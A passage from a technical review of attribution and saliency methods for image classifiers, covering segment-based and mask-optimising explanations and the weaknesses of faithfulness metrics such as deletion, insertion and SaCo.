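| Quick-Shift, LIME's default | 0.52 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

These scores measure plausibility, and the researchers tuned the algorithms to maximise them, so they don't establish which segmentation is most faithful. But they show how strongly the segmentation can affect a map, because the network and images stayed the same. Tuning Quick-Shift alone raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.89.

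SLIC groups pixels by colour and position. According to *Re-purposing SAM into Efficient Visual Projectors for MLLM-Based Referring Image Segmentation* (2025), it often mixes an object with its background and splits large objects. Segment Anything (SAM), a model trained on a very large number of images, follows object outlines more closely. But *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) found that SAM can also merge distinct regions or divide one object into several. If one segment contains both a husky's leg and the snow around it, the segment's score can't show which of the two the classifier used.

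### Adding up pixel scores in XRAI

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, avoid relying on a single segmentation by running the Felzenszwalb algorithm at six scales. The resulting segments overlap, and small ones compete with large ones. XRAI computes an Integrated Gradients map from a black and a white baseline, so that neither dark nor bright pixels lose their attribution. It then starts with an empty mask $M$ and repeatedly adds the segment $s$ with the highest average attribution over the pixels not yet covered:

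$$g_s = \frac{1}{\text{area}(s \setminus M)}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The order in which segments join the mask is their ranking.

Kapishnikov and colleagues use an artificial two-pixel image to justify the use of regions. Both pixels matter equally near the input. Integrated Gradients sometimes gives one of them an attribution of zero, but the sum of their attributions is always correct. However, the region containing both pixels is the whole image, and Integrated Gradients guarantees the sum over a whole image, so the example doesn't show that the sum over part of an image is reliable.

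"XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions" tests the method by starting from a blurred image and sharpening the highest-ranked areas first. It plots the class probability against the compressed file size instead of the sharpened area, because it considers the area measure unfair to methods that produce connected regions. On a ResNet-50, the area under the curve was 0.749 for XRAI and 0.575 for Integrated Gradients with the same two baselines, so the regions helped considerably, but Grad-CAM scored 0.760. On an Inception network, XRAI scored 0.720 and Grad-CAM 0.703.

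XRAI's advantage was much larger in localisation, where it scored 0.836 to Grad-CAM's 0.742. The segments follow edges in the photograph, which helps a map match an object's outline whether or not the model depends on the whole object.

Averaging over a segment can also hide small pieces of evidence. Suppose a watermark in one patch adds 0.4 to the score, and the other 39 patches in its segment add nothing. The segment averages 0.01 per patch, so XRAI ranks it below a 10-patch segment that adds only 0.2 in total. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which applied XRAI to app screens, likewise warns that summarising by region may leave out important details.

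### Shapley values for SAM's regions

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) combines SAM with Shapley values. SAM divides the photograph into regions, which the paper calls concepts, and the method estimates a Shapley value for each. To avoid running the classifier for every sample, the method trains a small surrogate for that one image. The surrogate takes a list of visible regions, predicts the features that the classifier would compute from them, and passes these to the classifier's own final layer. The researchers used 50,000 samples for the estimates. With only 12 regions, running the classifier on all 4,096 subsets would be simpler and would remove the surrogate's error.

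With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the method scored 83.4 in insertion, compared with 76.6 for LIME on superpixels. In deletion, where lower is better, it scored 23.8 against 25.3. The two methods used different regions and different estimators, so these results can't show how much SAM contributed. In a separate test that used SAM's regions throughout, replacing the method's surrogate with a linear one lowered insertion from 81.8 to 78.1, so at least part of the gain probably came from the estimator. The original surrogate took about 245 seconds per image, compared with 36 for the linear one.

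SAM did make the explanations more appealing. Sun and colleagues had graduate students compare eight explanations for each of 200 images, with three students judging each image. At least two of the three preferred the SAM-based explanation for 137 images. This is evidence of interpretability, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge can conflict with faithfulness. They note that very large superpixels can make explanations more complete and readable but less accurate, and that the right size is often hard to choose. They also found signs that SAM works less well on some unusual kinds of image.

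### Searching for a small set of regions

Another approach is to look for a few regions that together preserve the prediction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, start with an empty set and keep adding the region that most improves an objective with four equally weighted parts:

- Confidence is high when a separately trained model is certain about the selected regions.
- Effectiveness is high when the selected regions differ from one another.
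- Consistency is high when the selected regions alone produce features similar to the target's, so it looks for sufficient evidence.
- Collaboration is high when the remaining regions no longer produce such features, so it looks for necessary evidence.

Ranking 12 regions this way takes $12 + 11 + \dots + 1 = 78$ evaluations of the objective instead of 4,096. The method forms the regions by ranking square patches with an existing attribution map and grouping patches of similar rank, so unlike a segment, a region may contain patches that lie far apart. A poor starting map can therefore separate patches that belong together.

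Chen and colleagues prove that the search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The proof assumes that every added region helps and that the objective is submodular, meaning that a region adds less as the set grows. Two patches that are useful to the model only together violate submodularity, because each adds more once the other is in the set. Neither adds anything on its own, so the search initially scores them no higher than an irrelevant patch.

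Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in their follow-up with the same main title, *Less is More*. Their new method, LiMA, allows regions to be redundant, to depend on each other or to interfere, so the 63% guarantee no longer applies. LiMA takes its regions from superpixels or SAM instead of an earlier attribution map. It searches for the most and least important regions at the same time, which makes it 1.6 times as fast as the plain search. Across eight large pretrained models, LiMA improved insertion by an average of 36.3% and deletion by 39.6% over earlier methods. Its objective rewards much the same properties as these two tests, which may explain part of the gain.

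### Segments on a vision transformer

Segment borders rarely line up with the borders of a transformer's patches. A square segment of 56 by 56 pixels touches 16 to 25 patches of a ViT-B/16, depending on its position. Dropping the token of every patch the segment touches removes 1.3 to 2 times the intended area. Neighbouring segments also share patches, so hiding one removes part of the other.

One solution is to assign each patch to the segment that covers most of it. Each token then belongs to exactly one segment, so the software can drop a segment's tokens without choosing a fill for the removed pixels. However, the segments' outlines become jagged, and any segment too thin to cover most of a patch is lost.

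Filling the pixels instead keeps the segment's exact outline, which can be a disadvantage. In the earlier goldfish example, a transformer still recognised the fish from its flat silhouette. SAM's regions are particularly likely to leave such silhouettes because they follow objects closely. The object's segment could then get a low score even though the model depends on the object.

#### Keeping the segmenter and randomising the model

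A map made of good segments can look convincing whatever the model does. One way to check for this is to randomize all the model's weights and recompute the map with the same image and segments. This can change the segments' scores but not their outlines. If people find the new map as convincing as the old one, its convincing appearance comes from the segmenter.

The segment scores from the two models should also be compared directly. Another test hides segments from the trained model in the order given by the randomised model. The original map should do clearly better than this ordering, and the difference is the part of its performance that isn't due to the segmenter.

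Kapishnikov and colleagues ran a related check on the pixel maps beneath XRAI, comparing a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels. The Integrated Gradients maps differed, and the researchers argue that XRAI must therefore depend on the model too. Its ranking of segments does, but averaging random pixel scores over well-drawn segments would still produce a map with clean outlines. The user study by Sun and colleagues had no randomised control either, so the students may simply have preferred SAM's outlines.

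### Learning which patches to keep

Learned masks don't need a segmenter. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *VISION DIFFMASK*, train 14 small networks, or gates, to read a vision transformer's patch embeddings and hidden layers and vote on which patches to keep. Training takes place once on a whole dataset, after which the gates predict a mask for each new image. A patch $x_i$ with mask value $z_i$ becomes

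$$\hat x_i = z_i\,x_i + (1 - z_i)\,b$$

where $b$ is a learned filler that all images share. Training keeps as few patches as possible while holding the difference between the original and masked class probabilities below a set limit.

The researchers tested Vision DiffMask on a task with a known answer. They trained a transformer to count the red squares in a 3 by 3 grid, which it did perfectly, and accepted a mask as faithful if it kept either all the red squares or all the other squares. In the examples they show, Vision DiffMask always met this criterion, while Grad-CAM, attention rollout and Transformer Attribution sometimes failed.

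The learned filler makes this test less conclusive. If the transformer processed $b$ as red, a mask could hide every red square without changing the count. The gates also take input from late layers, which already contain the model's answer, so the shape of a mask could in principle encode that answer.

On CIFAR-10, Vision DiffMask was the best of the four methods when the least important patches were removed first, with an area under the accuracy curve of 21.8, compared with 17.8 for attention rollout. When the most important patches were removed first, where lower is better, it did worse than Transformer Attribution, scoring 12.9 to 9.8. Nalmpantis and colleagues explain that Vision DiffMask's masks are almost all-or-nothing, so they barely rank the patches that are kept.

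### SEAMS and the pixels that are enough

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, optimise a new mask for every image. Their method, SEAMS, searches for the fewest pixels that preserve a chosen output, and works on any image network that provides gradients. Each pixel has an adjustable number $\ell$, which the method converts into a mask value between 0 and 1:

$$u = \text{softplus}(\ell), \qquad M = \text{clip}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{u}{\text{mean}(u)},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

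Softplus makes the numbers positive, and $\alpha$ is the budget, the largest share of the image that the mask can keep on average. Because of the division by the mean, raising one pixel's value of $u$ lowers the mask values of the others. With a budget of 0.25 and four equal pixels, each gets a mask value of 0.25. If their values of $u$ are 7, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the first gets 0.875 and the others almost nothing. The budget starts at 0.25, and the optimisation adjusts it along with the mask.

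#### Filling the image from itself

SEAMS replaces the hidden pixels with two altered versions of the same photograph. One is a distractor that the software has rotated, distorted and recoloured, and the other is heavily blurred:

$$\tilde x = M \odot x + M'' \odot x_{\text{dist}} + N \odot x_{\text{blur}}$$

with $M'' = \min(1 - M, \alpha)$ and $N = 1 - M - M''$. A fully hidden pixel is therefore a mixture of $\alpha$ parts distractor and $1 - \alpha$ parts blur. As the budget shrinks, the distractor fades. On ten images, the final budget for preserving a class probability averaged 1.5% on ViT-B/16, so by then the hidden area was almost entirely a blurred copy of the original.

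The loss compares the output $g$ for the filled image with its original value $y^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\Big[\big\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde x)) - y^*\big\rVert^2\Big] + 2\alpha$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ stands for random crops, rotations and changes of colour or sharpness. If the original probability is 1, a drop to 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.01, the same as adding 0.5% of the image to the budget.

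The user can choose whether the mask should preserve a class probability, the class token's final vector or all the patch tokens. In a photograph of a sundae, a ViT-S/16 gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" selected the white scoop with a budget of 1.6%, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" selected the brown sauce with a budget of 1.4%. Preserving the class token required a budget of 10.5%, and that mask covered both the scoop and the sauce.

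#### Sufficient, but not always necessary

When SEAMS preserved the class probability on ViT-S/16, it scored 0.822 in insertion and 0.257 in deletion. Trędowicz and colleagues compared it with other methods on larger models. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) |
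|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 64.9 | 68.1 | 74.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 57.7 | 61.9 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 53.2 | 59.3 | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 50.0 | 56.4 | 26.0 | 23.2 |
| AttnLRP | 49.2 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 66.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.0 | 54.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 |

The first two tests fill hidden pixels with the average colour, and the last two interpolate from nearby visible pixels. SEAMS leads in the first three tests, but in the last it falls behind LeGrad and iGOS++, an earlier method that also optimises a mask. This fits its objective, because a small set of pixels can be sufficient while the rest of the image still contains enough evidence for the class. In a photograph with many strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep only one or a few. The model may therefore still use areas that SEAMS leaves blank.

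The 10% test needs particular caution because interpolation can rebuild a picture from scattered pixels. On ViT-S/16, keeping a random 10% of the pixels preserved an average probability of 51.6%, while keeping a solid box in the centre preserved 13.5%. SEAMS preserved 58.8% and Integrated Gradients only 28.3%. LeGrad's low score in the table may therefore be due as much to its compact patches as to any lack of faithfulness.

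The fill also affects how sufficient the masks appear. Over ten images, the class probability averaged 0.934 when the hidden area was filled with blur and 0.682 when it was filled with plain grey. For a picture of a coucal, a kind of bird, the probability fell from 1.000 with blur to 0.261 with grey. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe the selected pixels as sufficient together with the fill, a condition that a reader who sees only the mask could easily miss.

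#### Stability and cost

In five runs with different random seeds on ViT-S/16, the masks for a class probability had an average correlation of 0.84 and an overlap of 0.62. But every run started from the same uniform mask, so the seeds changed only the random alterations. Starting from different masks would better test whether the image contains several equally sufficient sets of pixels.

Randomising all the model's weights changed the masks substantially. The new masks had a correlation of 0.28 with the originals and an overlap of 0.04, with no segmenter to make them look alike. Masks from two trained networks, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, had a similar correlation with each other (0.27) but a higher overlap (0.13).

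The standard setting uses 2,000 optimisation steps with four filled images each, for a total of 8,000 forward and backward passes. This takes about 40 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card when the software processes images in batches. The comparison in the table used 500 steps and the median of three masks, which took 49 seconds on another card, compared with 1.1 seconds for DAVE. More steps don't always help. On 100 images, the score in the 10% test fell from 79.6 with 50 steps to 73.1 with 500, because longer optimisation makes the mask sparser and leaves fewer pixels properly ranked.

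#### Could a mask exploit the model?

SEAMS uses the model's gradients to adjust 50,176 mask values, which gives it far more freedom than a method that scores 12 segments. It might find a mask that produces the right output for reasons unrelated to how the model recognised the photograph, much as an adversarial pattern can trigger a class without showing the object. The mask can't add arbitrary colours, but it can create new edges and textures where sharp pixels meet blurred ones. The random crops and rotations make such a mask harder to find, since a pattern that depended on exact positions would stop working.

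Trędowicz and colleagues tested whether masks made for one network also work on another. With 10% of the pixels kept, masks from ViT-S/16 preserved 53.6% of the class probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 43.9% for a random scatter of pixels. This 9.7-point lead is larger than the 7.2-point lead on ViT-S/16 itself, so the masks don't seem to depend on a quirk of one network. They could still be exploiting the networks, because adversarial patterns can also transfer, especially between networks trained on the same photographs.

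## How faithfulness is measured and where the measures fail

Nobody knows the true attribution map for a photograph, so researchers test maps indirectly. They remove parts of the image, compare the map with the object's outline, scramble the model's weights, or build artificial images whose parts they control. Each test depends on an assumption about the model or the altered images, and when that assumption fails, an unfaithful map can score well.

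### What deletion and insertion leave out

The deletion and insertion tests use only the order of a map's scores. Suppose one map gives three patches scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. Both maps get the same result in both tests, although the first gives the top patch half of the total score and the second gives it almost all of it.

The tests also change the image cumulatively. By the time deletion reaches a low-ranked patch, the higher-ranked ones are gone, so the curve is weak evidence of what that patch does in the intact photograph. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu et al.) illustrates this with a picture of a linnet. Removing the top-ranked 30% of pixels lowered a ViT-B's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the ranking came from Transformer Attribution, raw attention or a random map, so all three got high scores.

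When parts of an image are masked, the model's score falls both because the model loses information and because it has to process an unnatural image. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates this problem on VGG-16, a convolutional network, by including random masking in the comparison.

Studies of vision transformers disagree about how well random attribution maps perform against established methods. Wu and colleagues found that, under the usual measures, random maps were comparable to several established methods and sometimes beat Transformer Attribution and AttCAT. Mehri and colleagues ran a deletion test on ViT-B in which the random map came last with 26.5, and the next lowest method scored 33.3. The size of the removed pieces may explain the disagreement. Wu and colleagues gave every pixel its own random score, so each step removed pixels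 scattered across the whole image, while Mehri and colleagues removed whole patches. Removing scattered pixels can damage every patch at once, which makes a random map look good at finding important pixels. A random map is therefore a fair control only if its pieces are as large as those of the maps it is compared with.

### How the fill changes the ranking

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combined five ways of filling removed regions, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 variants of the deletion test. They used each variant to rank the same attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. The variants produced 17 different rankings when the most important regions were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy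 for Attribution Methods* also reports that different evaluation strategies give conflicting rankings.

The table shows how three methods ranked, from best to worst, with two of the fills:

| Fill | Most important removed first | Least important removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from another training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradient | LRP, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients |
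| Inpainting by a diffusion model | LRP, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradient |

Integrated Gradients comes first in two of these tests and last in the other two. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone wanting to promote a particular method could choose the version in which it did best.

Much of the disagreement between removal tests has been traced to how the model responds when regions are removed in random order. Let $r$ be the average probability of the original class during random removal. If the removed regions are filled with content from other images, this probability falls quickly and $r$ is low. When $r$ is 0.2, removing the most important regions first can lower the average by at most 0.2, while removing the least important first can raise it by up to 0.8. With a fill that keeps $r$ at 0.8, the first order can lower the average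 by up to 0.8, but the second can raise it by at most 0.2. In either case, one of the two orders can show only a small difference between good and bad maps.

Their solution, symmetric relevance gain, adds the improvements over random removal in the two orders:

$$\text{SRG} = (\text{LIF} - r) + (r - \text{MIF}) = \text{LIF} - \text{MIF}$$

LIF is the area under the curve when the least important regions are removed first, and MIF is the area when the most important are removed first. Subtracting MIF from LIF cancels the random level, so a random map scores zero on average. Across the 40 versions, this measure gave only 7 different rankings, which varied in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score fell to 0.0005, from 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate gains.

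Insertion minus deletion equals symmetric relevance gain only if both tests use the same fill, because restoring the most important regions first then produces the same images, in reverse order, as removing the least important first. But many studies, including the one by Izadi and colleagues, start insertion from a blurred image and fill deleted pixels with a constant value. With different fills, a random map may have a nonzero score, so studies should report that score next to the others.

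Symmetric relevance gain makes rankings more consistent, but a consistent ranking can still be wrong. The measure also doesn't distinguish between necessary and sufficient evidence. A method with a LIF of 0.8 and a MIF of 0.5 scores 0.3, and so does one with 0.5 and 0.2, although the first is better at finding regions that preserve the class and the second is better at finding regions whose loss destroys it. The 40 rankings come from convolutional networks, so they don't show how much the measure helps on transformers.

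Blücher and colleagues examined fills on a vision transformer. Dropping tokens preserved the original class about as well as diffusion inpainting, and the two methods produced similar hidden activations. They consider this an argument for inpainting, since dropped tokens need no artificial pixels. It also makes dropping tokens look less disruptive than a crude fill. But a high $r$ doesn't prove that a fill is neutral. Given half a dog, a diffusion model may paint the other half back in, and the classifier then keeps its prediction because the evidence has been restored.

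### What localisation assumes

Most localisation tests leave the photograph as it is, so they avoid the problem of filling in removed regions. But they work only if the model relies on the labelled object and little else, which is clearly untrue of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

Background can also affect a model's score without being evidence for any class. Suppose a model measures the brightness of an animal's fur and subtracts the brightness of the background to correct for lighting. The species can't be inferred from the background alone, but changing the background changes the score. A faithful map therefore has to give the background some attribution, which would lower the map's result on every localisation test.

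Localisation tests can also contradict each other. In the evaluation of DAVE on ViT-B, AttnLRP beats LeGrad in the grid test and loses to it in the energy test. The results of Izadi and colleagues on CLIP-L contain a similar reversal for Input×Gradient combined across layers:

| Test on CLIP-L | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point on the object | 49.22 | 36.72 |
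| Average precision for the object's outline | 43.18 | 51.09 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 8.69 | 30.97 |

The correction seems to hurt results on the pointing game and improve them on the other two measures. The pointing game is the weakest evidence in the table because it uses only one pixel per image and each of its scores has an uncertainty of about 4.4 points. Still, anyone who reported only the pointing game would have concluded that the correction hurts.

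The grid test, which joins four photographs of different classes into a square, has a sounder basis than comparing a map with the outline of one object. Most of the evidence for a class probably lies somewhere in its own photograph, so a map that highlights the snow around a wolf can still do well. However, the input is unnatural, because classifiers rarely see four joined photographs in training. Evidence for one class can also appear in another class's photograph, for instance when two of the photographs show similar animals.

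### SaCo and the size of the scores

SaCo, the measure that Wu and colleagues proposed, takes account of how large the attributions are. It sorts the pixels by attribution and divides them into $K$ equal groups, usually ten. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour, restoring the photograph in between, and records the drop $d_i$ in the predicted class's probability. Let $s_i$ be the total attribution of group $i$, with the groups in descending order. The score is

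$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is $+1$ if $d_i \geq d_j$ and $-1$ otherwise. Each pair of groups counts in favour of the map if the group with the higher attribution has at least as large an effect, and against it if not. Pairs with a bigger difference in attribution count for more.

For example, a map might give three groups attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while removing each group lowers the probability by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05 respectively. Each pair of groups contributes the difference between its attributions, which counts as negative if the pair is in the wrong order. The first group has a higher attribution than the second, but removing it lowers the probability less, so that pair contributes −0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order and contribute 0.5 and 0.2. The contributions sum to 0.4, and dividing by the total of the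 differences, which is 1, gives a score of 0.4. A map with every pair in the right order would score 1, and one with every pair reversed would score −1.

#### Ten methods against a random map

Random maps scored close to zero on all three datasets that Wu and colleagues used. The table gives the scores of ten methods on ImageNet, averaged over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, for three different numbers of groups. Partial LRP stops the propagation at an attention layer instead of continuing to the image.

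| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAtt | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| AttCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
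| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

GenAtt ranks first for every number of groups tested, but the order of the other methods depends on that number. AttCAT ranks sixth with 5 groups and nearly matches GenAtt when there are 20. Wu and colleagues let the number vary with the needs of the evaluation, which gives researchers another setting that can change the result.

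Their ablation with ten groups separates the effects of gradients and of combining layers. The last layer's attention scored 0.184, and combining all layers raised this to 0.245. Adding gradients to the last layer alone gave 0.378, and adding them to all layers combined gave 0.456. On this measure, gradients add about 0.2 and combining layers adds 0.06 to 0.08.

#### Where SaCo falls short

SaCo's score depends on the size of each group's attribution but only on the order of the groups' effects. If the drops in the worked example were 0.06, 0.9 and 0.05, the score would still be 0.4, even though the second group would have fifteen times the effect of the first with half the attribution. So SaCo only partly tests whether larger gaps in attribution correspond to larger gaps in influence.

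Redundancy is another difficulty, because SaCo hides only one group at a time. If the rest of the image always contains enough evidence for the class, all the drops are tiny, and chance differences between them decide whether each pair counts for or against the map. If the drops were exactly equal, every pair would count in favour, and any map, even a random one, would score 1.

The groups also depend on the map. If a map's high pixels are scattered, each group hides specks all over the photograph, and the groups are likely to have similar effects. This could have lowered the scores of methods that trace attribution back to single pixels, but it can't explain all the low scores, since Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth.

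*Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) uses magnitude-aligned scoring alongside insertion and deletion to also account for the size of the attributions. As insertion reveals the image, this method compares the class probability with the share of the total attribution revealed so far and subtracts a penalty for the difference. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty lowers an insertion score of 0.896 by 0.223.

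The penalty is misleading when either of two patches is enough for the model to predict the class. After the first patch appears, the probability is already 1. A map that gives each patch 0.5 has revealed only half its attribution by then, so it is penalized. A map that gives nearly everything to one patch receives almost no penalty, although the even map describes the model better. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the measure encourages sparse maps that show the minimum needed for the prediction.

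### Tests with a known answer

#### Randomising the model

An attribution map that reflects what a model has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by comparing a trained network's maps with those produced after replacing its weights with random ones and, separately, with those from a network trained on randomly assigned labels. Guided backpropagation's maps look sharp and convincing, but randomising the upper layers changed them little, so they could not have depended much on what those layers had learned.

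The weight-randomization test can expose a method that mostly traces edges in the photograph, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Attention rollout would probably pass on a vision transformer, because random weights produce different attention, even though it gives the same map for every class. A map could also pass by changing in ways unrelated to the prediction.

The result also depends on how the researcher compares the maps. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image's outlines can remain visible even after the gradient has changed completely. A researcher comparing the two maps by eye might then judge them similar even though their patch rankings have little in common.

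#### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset that lets researchers remove evidence without leaving a hole in the image. It contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 artificial bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail on a neutral body, and the software can redraw any bird without one of its parts.

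The training images include birds with missing parts, because a bird with no beak would otherwise be as unlike the training data as a grey square. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training label divides the probability equally among them. With this training, the change in the classifier's output when a part is removed should reflect the missing part more than the unfamiliarity of the image.

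For each test image, Hesse and colleagues removed one part at a time and recorded the drop in the logit. They added up the attribution inside each part and calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the drops. Their correctness score is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\rho$, averaged over the images, so a random ranking gets about 0.5. Other tests check whether the parts a map marks as important are enough for the model to predict the same species, whether removing them changes the prediction, and whether maps for two species highlight the parts that belong to each.

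The overall scores on ViT-B/16 were 0.87 for Transformer Attribution, 0.82 for Integrated Gradients, 0.77 for RISE, 0.66 for Grad-CAM and 0.57 for Input×Gradient. All the methods were weak on correctness. They tended to find the important areas but did not reliably show their relative importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that one score per region may be too crude a description of the model.

Some tests of attribution methods take as "ground truth" the drop in the model's score when one part of the object is removed. This drop measures the part's importance correctly only if the model processes the parts separately, which real networks need not do. Suppose a model can identify a bird species from either the beak and wings or the feet and tail. Removing any one part leaves a sufficient pair, so every drop may be close to zero even though the model uses all four parts.

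A good result on artificial birds has also been shown only for a classifier trained on them. The same idea could be applied to photographs by training a classifier on images with missing patches, but the result would then apply to that classifier and not the one already in use. The toy transformer of Schaffer and colleagues and the red-square task for Vision DiffMask have similar limits. They can show that a method fails on a model whose workings are known, but success there doesn't guarantee success on an ImageNet classifier.

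### How far the measures agree

Wu and colleagues scored individual images with SaCo and four older measures, then calculated the rank correlations between the measures. SaCo's correlation with each older measure was between 0.18 and 0.22, while the older measures had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo captures an aspect of faithfulness that the others miss. They may be right, but a noisy measure would also correlate weakly with the others, so the low correlations aren't enough to show this.

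Even 0.48 is modest for four measures that all remove pixels cumulatively. Integrated Gradients came out best on the three that remove the most important pixels first and worst on the one that removes the least important first. Blücher and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on ResNet-50, so the problem isn't confined to vision transformers.

Integrated Gradients shows how much a method's measured faithfulness can depend on the test. It scores 0.165 on SaCo, far below GenAtt's 0.456. It performs about as well as Input×Gradient in the deletion tests of Mehri and colleagues, but far better on FunnyBirds, where it comes close to Transformer Attribution. One likely reason is that FunnyBirds sums the attribution within each part, which cancels much of the pixel noise that remains when small regions are ranked. The models and images also differ, so these results don't directly contradict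 each other, but a claim such as "Integrated Gradients is unfaithful on vision transformers" needs to specify the test and the size of the regions.

### When a method resembles its test

A method can do well in a test because it performs nearly the same calculation as the test. An extreme example is MDA, by Walker and colleagues, which builds its map by optimising insertion and deletion. Starting from a blurred photograph, it reveals whichever patch raises the class probability most and repeats this until the probability reaches 90% of its original value. On ViT-B/16 this took about 48 of the 196 patches. MDA ranks the rest by starting from a black image and adding the patch that gives the lowest probability each time, so the least important patches are added first. It then chooses the size of the attributions to reduce the penalty in magnitude-aligned scoring.

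On 5,000 ImageNet images, MDA scored 0.856 on insertion, compared with 0.761 for TIS, the next best method. On deletion, where lower is better, MDA scored 0.232, worse than TIS at 0.196. Walker and colleagues explain that choosing the first patches to do well on insertion, which rewards sufficient evidence, can harm results on deletion, which rewards necessary evidence.

MDA's developers argue that it also does well on measures it wasn't optimised for. On ViT-B/32, it scores 0.122 in positive perturbation, where lower is better, and 0.789 in negative perturbation, where higher is better. The closest competitor scores 0.124 and 0.741. But these tests also mask pixels in order of attribution, and differ from the measures MDA was optimised for mainly by tracking accuracy instead of probability. Average precision for object outlines is a more independent test, and MDA leads there by 0.796 to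 0.758. However, it measures localisation rather than faithfulness, and the researchers chose the setting that suited MDA best.

Izadi and colleagues later tested MDA on other models and got much weaker results. On ViT-L, its insertion score was 62.12, below Grad-CAM's 70.40, and its insertion-minus-deletion score was 5.10 to Grad-CAM's 21.40. On DINOv2-L, it scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM, 27.75 to 26.65. The low insertion score on ViT-L is surprising because MDA is designed to maximise insertion. An order optimised for one kind of blur may not suit another, and differences between the models or implementations could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, MDA's original scores poorly predicted its scores in a slightly different version of the same tests.

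The resemblance can be less obvious. CAAP, which inserts activations into a blank image and reads the class score, also comes close to the insertion test. Shapley values benefit when their fill matches the fill of the test. Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage on a ResNet-50 with 25 regions per image, using a test that filled hidden regions from the surrounding pixels:

| Method | Fill used by the method | Symmetric relevance gain |
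|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Surrounding pixels | 0.47 |
| Shapley values | Mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | None | 0.35 |
| Deleting one region at a time | Surrounding pixels | 0.33 |
| Inserting one region at a time | Surrounding pixels | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | Black image as baseline | 0.23 |

Matching the fill improved the Shapley values' score by 0.07. Without the match, they still beat LRP by 0.05, so the match accounts for more than half of their lead in this test, but not all of it. Comparisons between perturbation methods would be more convincing if the test used a fill that none of the methods had used.

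### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even with better tests, some questions about a model can't be answered from its attribution map. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Complete here means that the attributions sum to the score for the image minus the average score for the baseline, and linear is meant in the sense of the Shapley axioms.

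The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, including ones that behave very differently near an image than far from it. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour, such as whether increasing a feature slightly would raise or lower the score. In the worst case over these models, the rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses add up to at most 1, which is no better than random guessing.

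A complete attribution method does not reveal whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has a single input with value 1 and baseline 0. One such model computes $f(x) = x$. Another, $g$, rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls with a slope of −2, so that $g(1) = 1$. Any complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both models, because both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline. But increasing the input to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.8.

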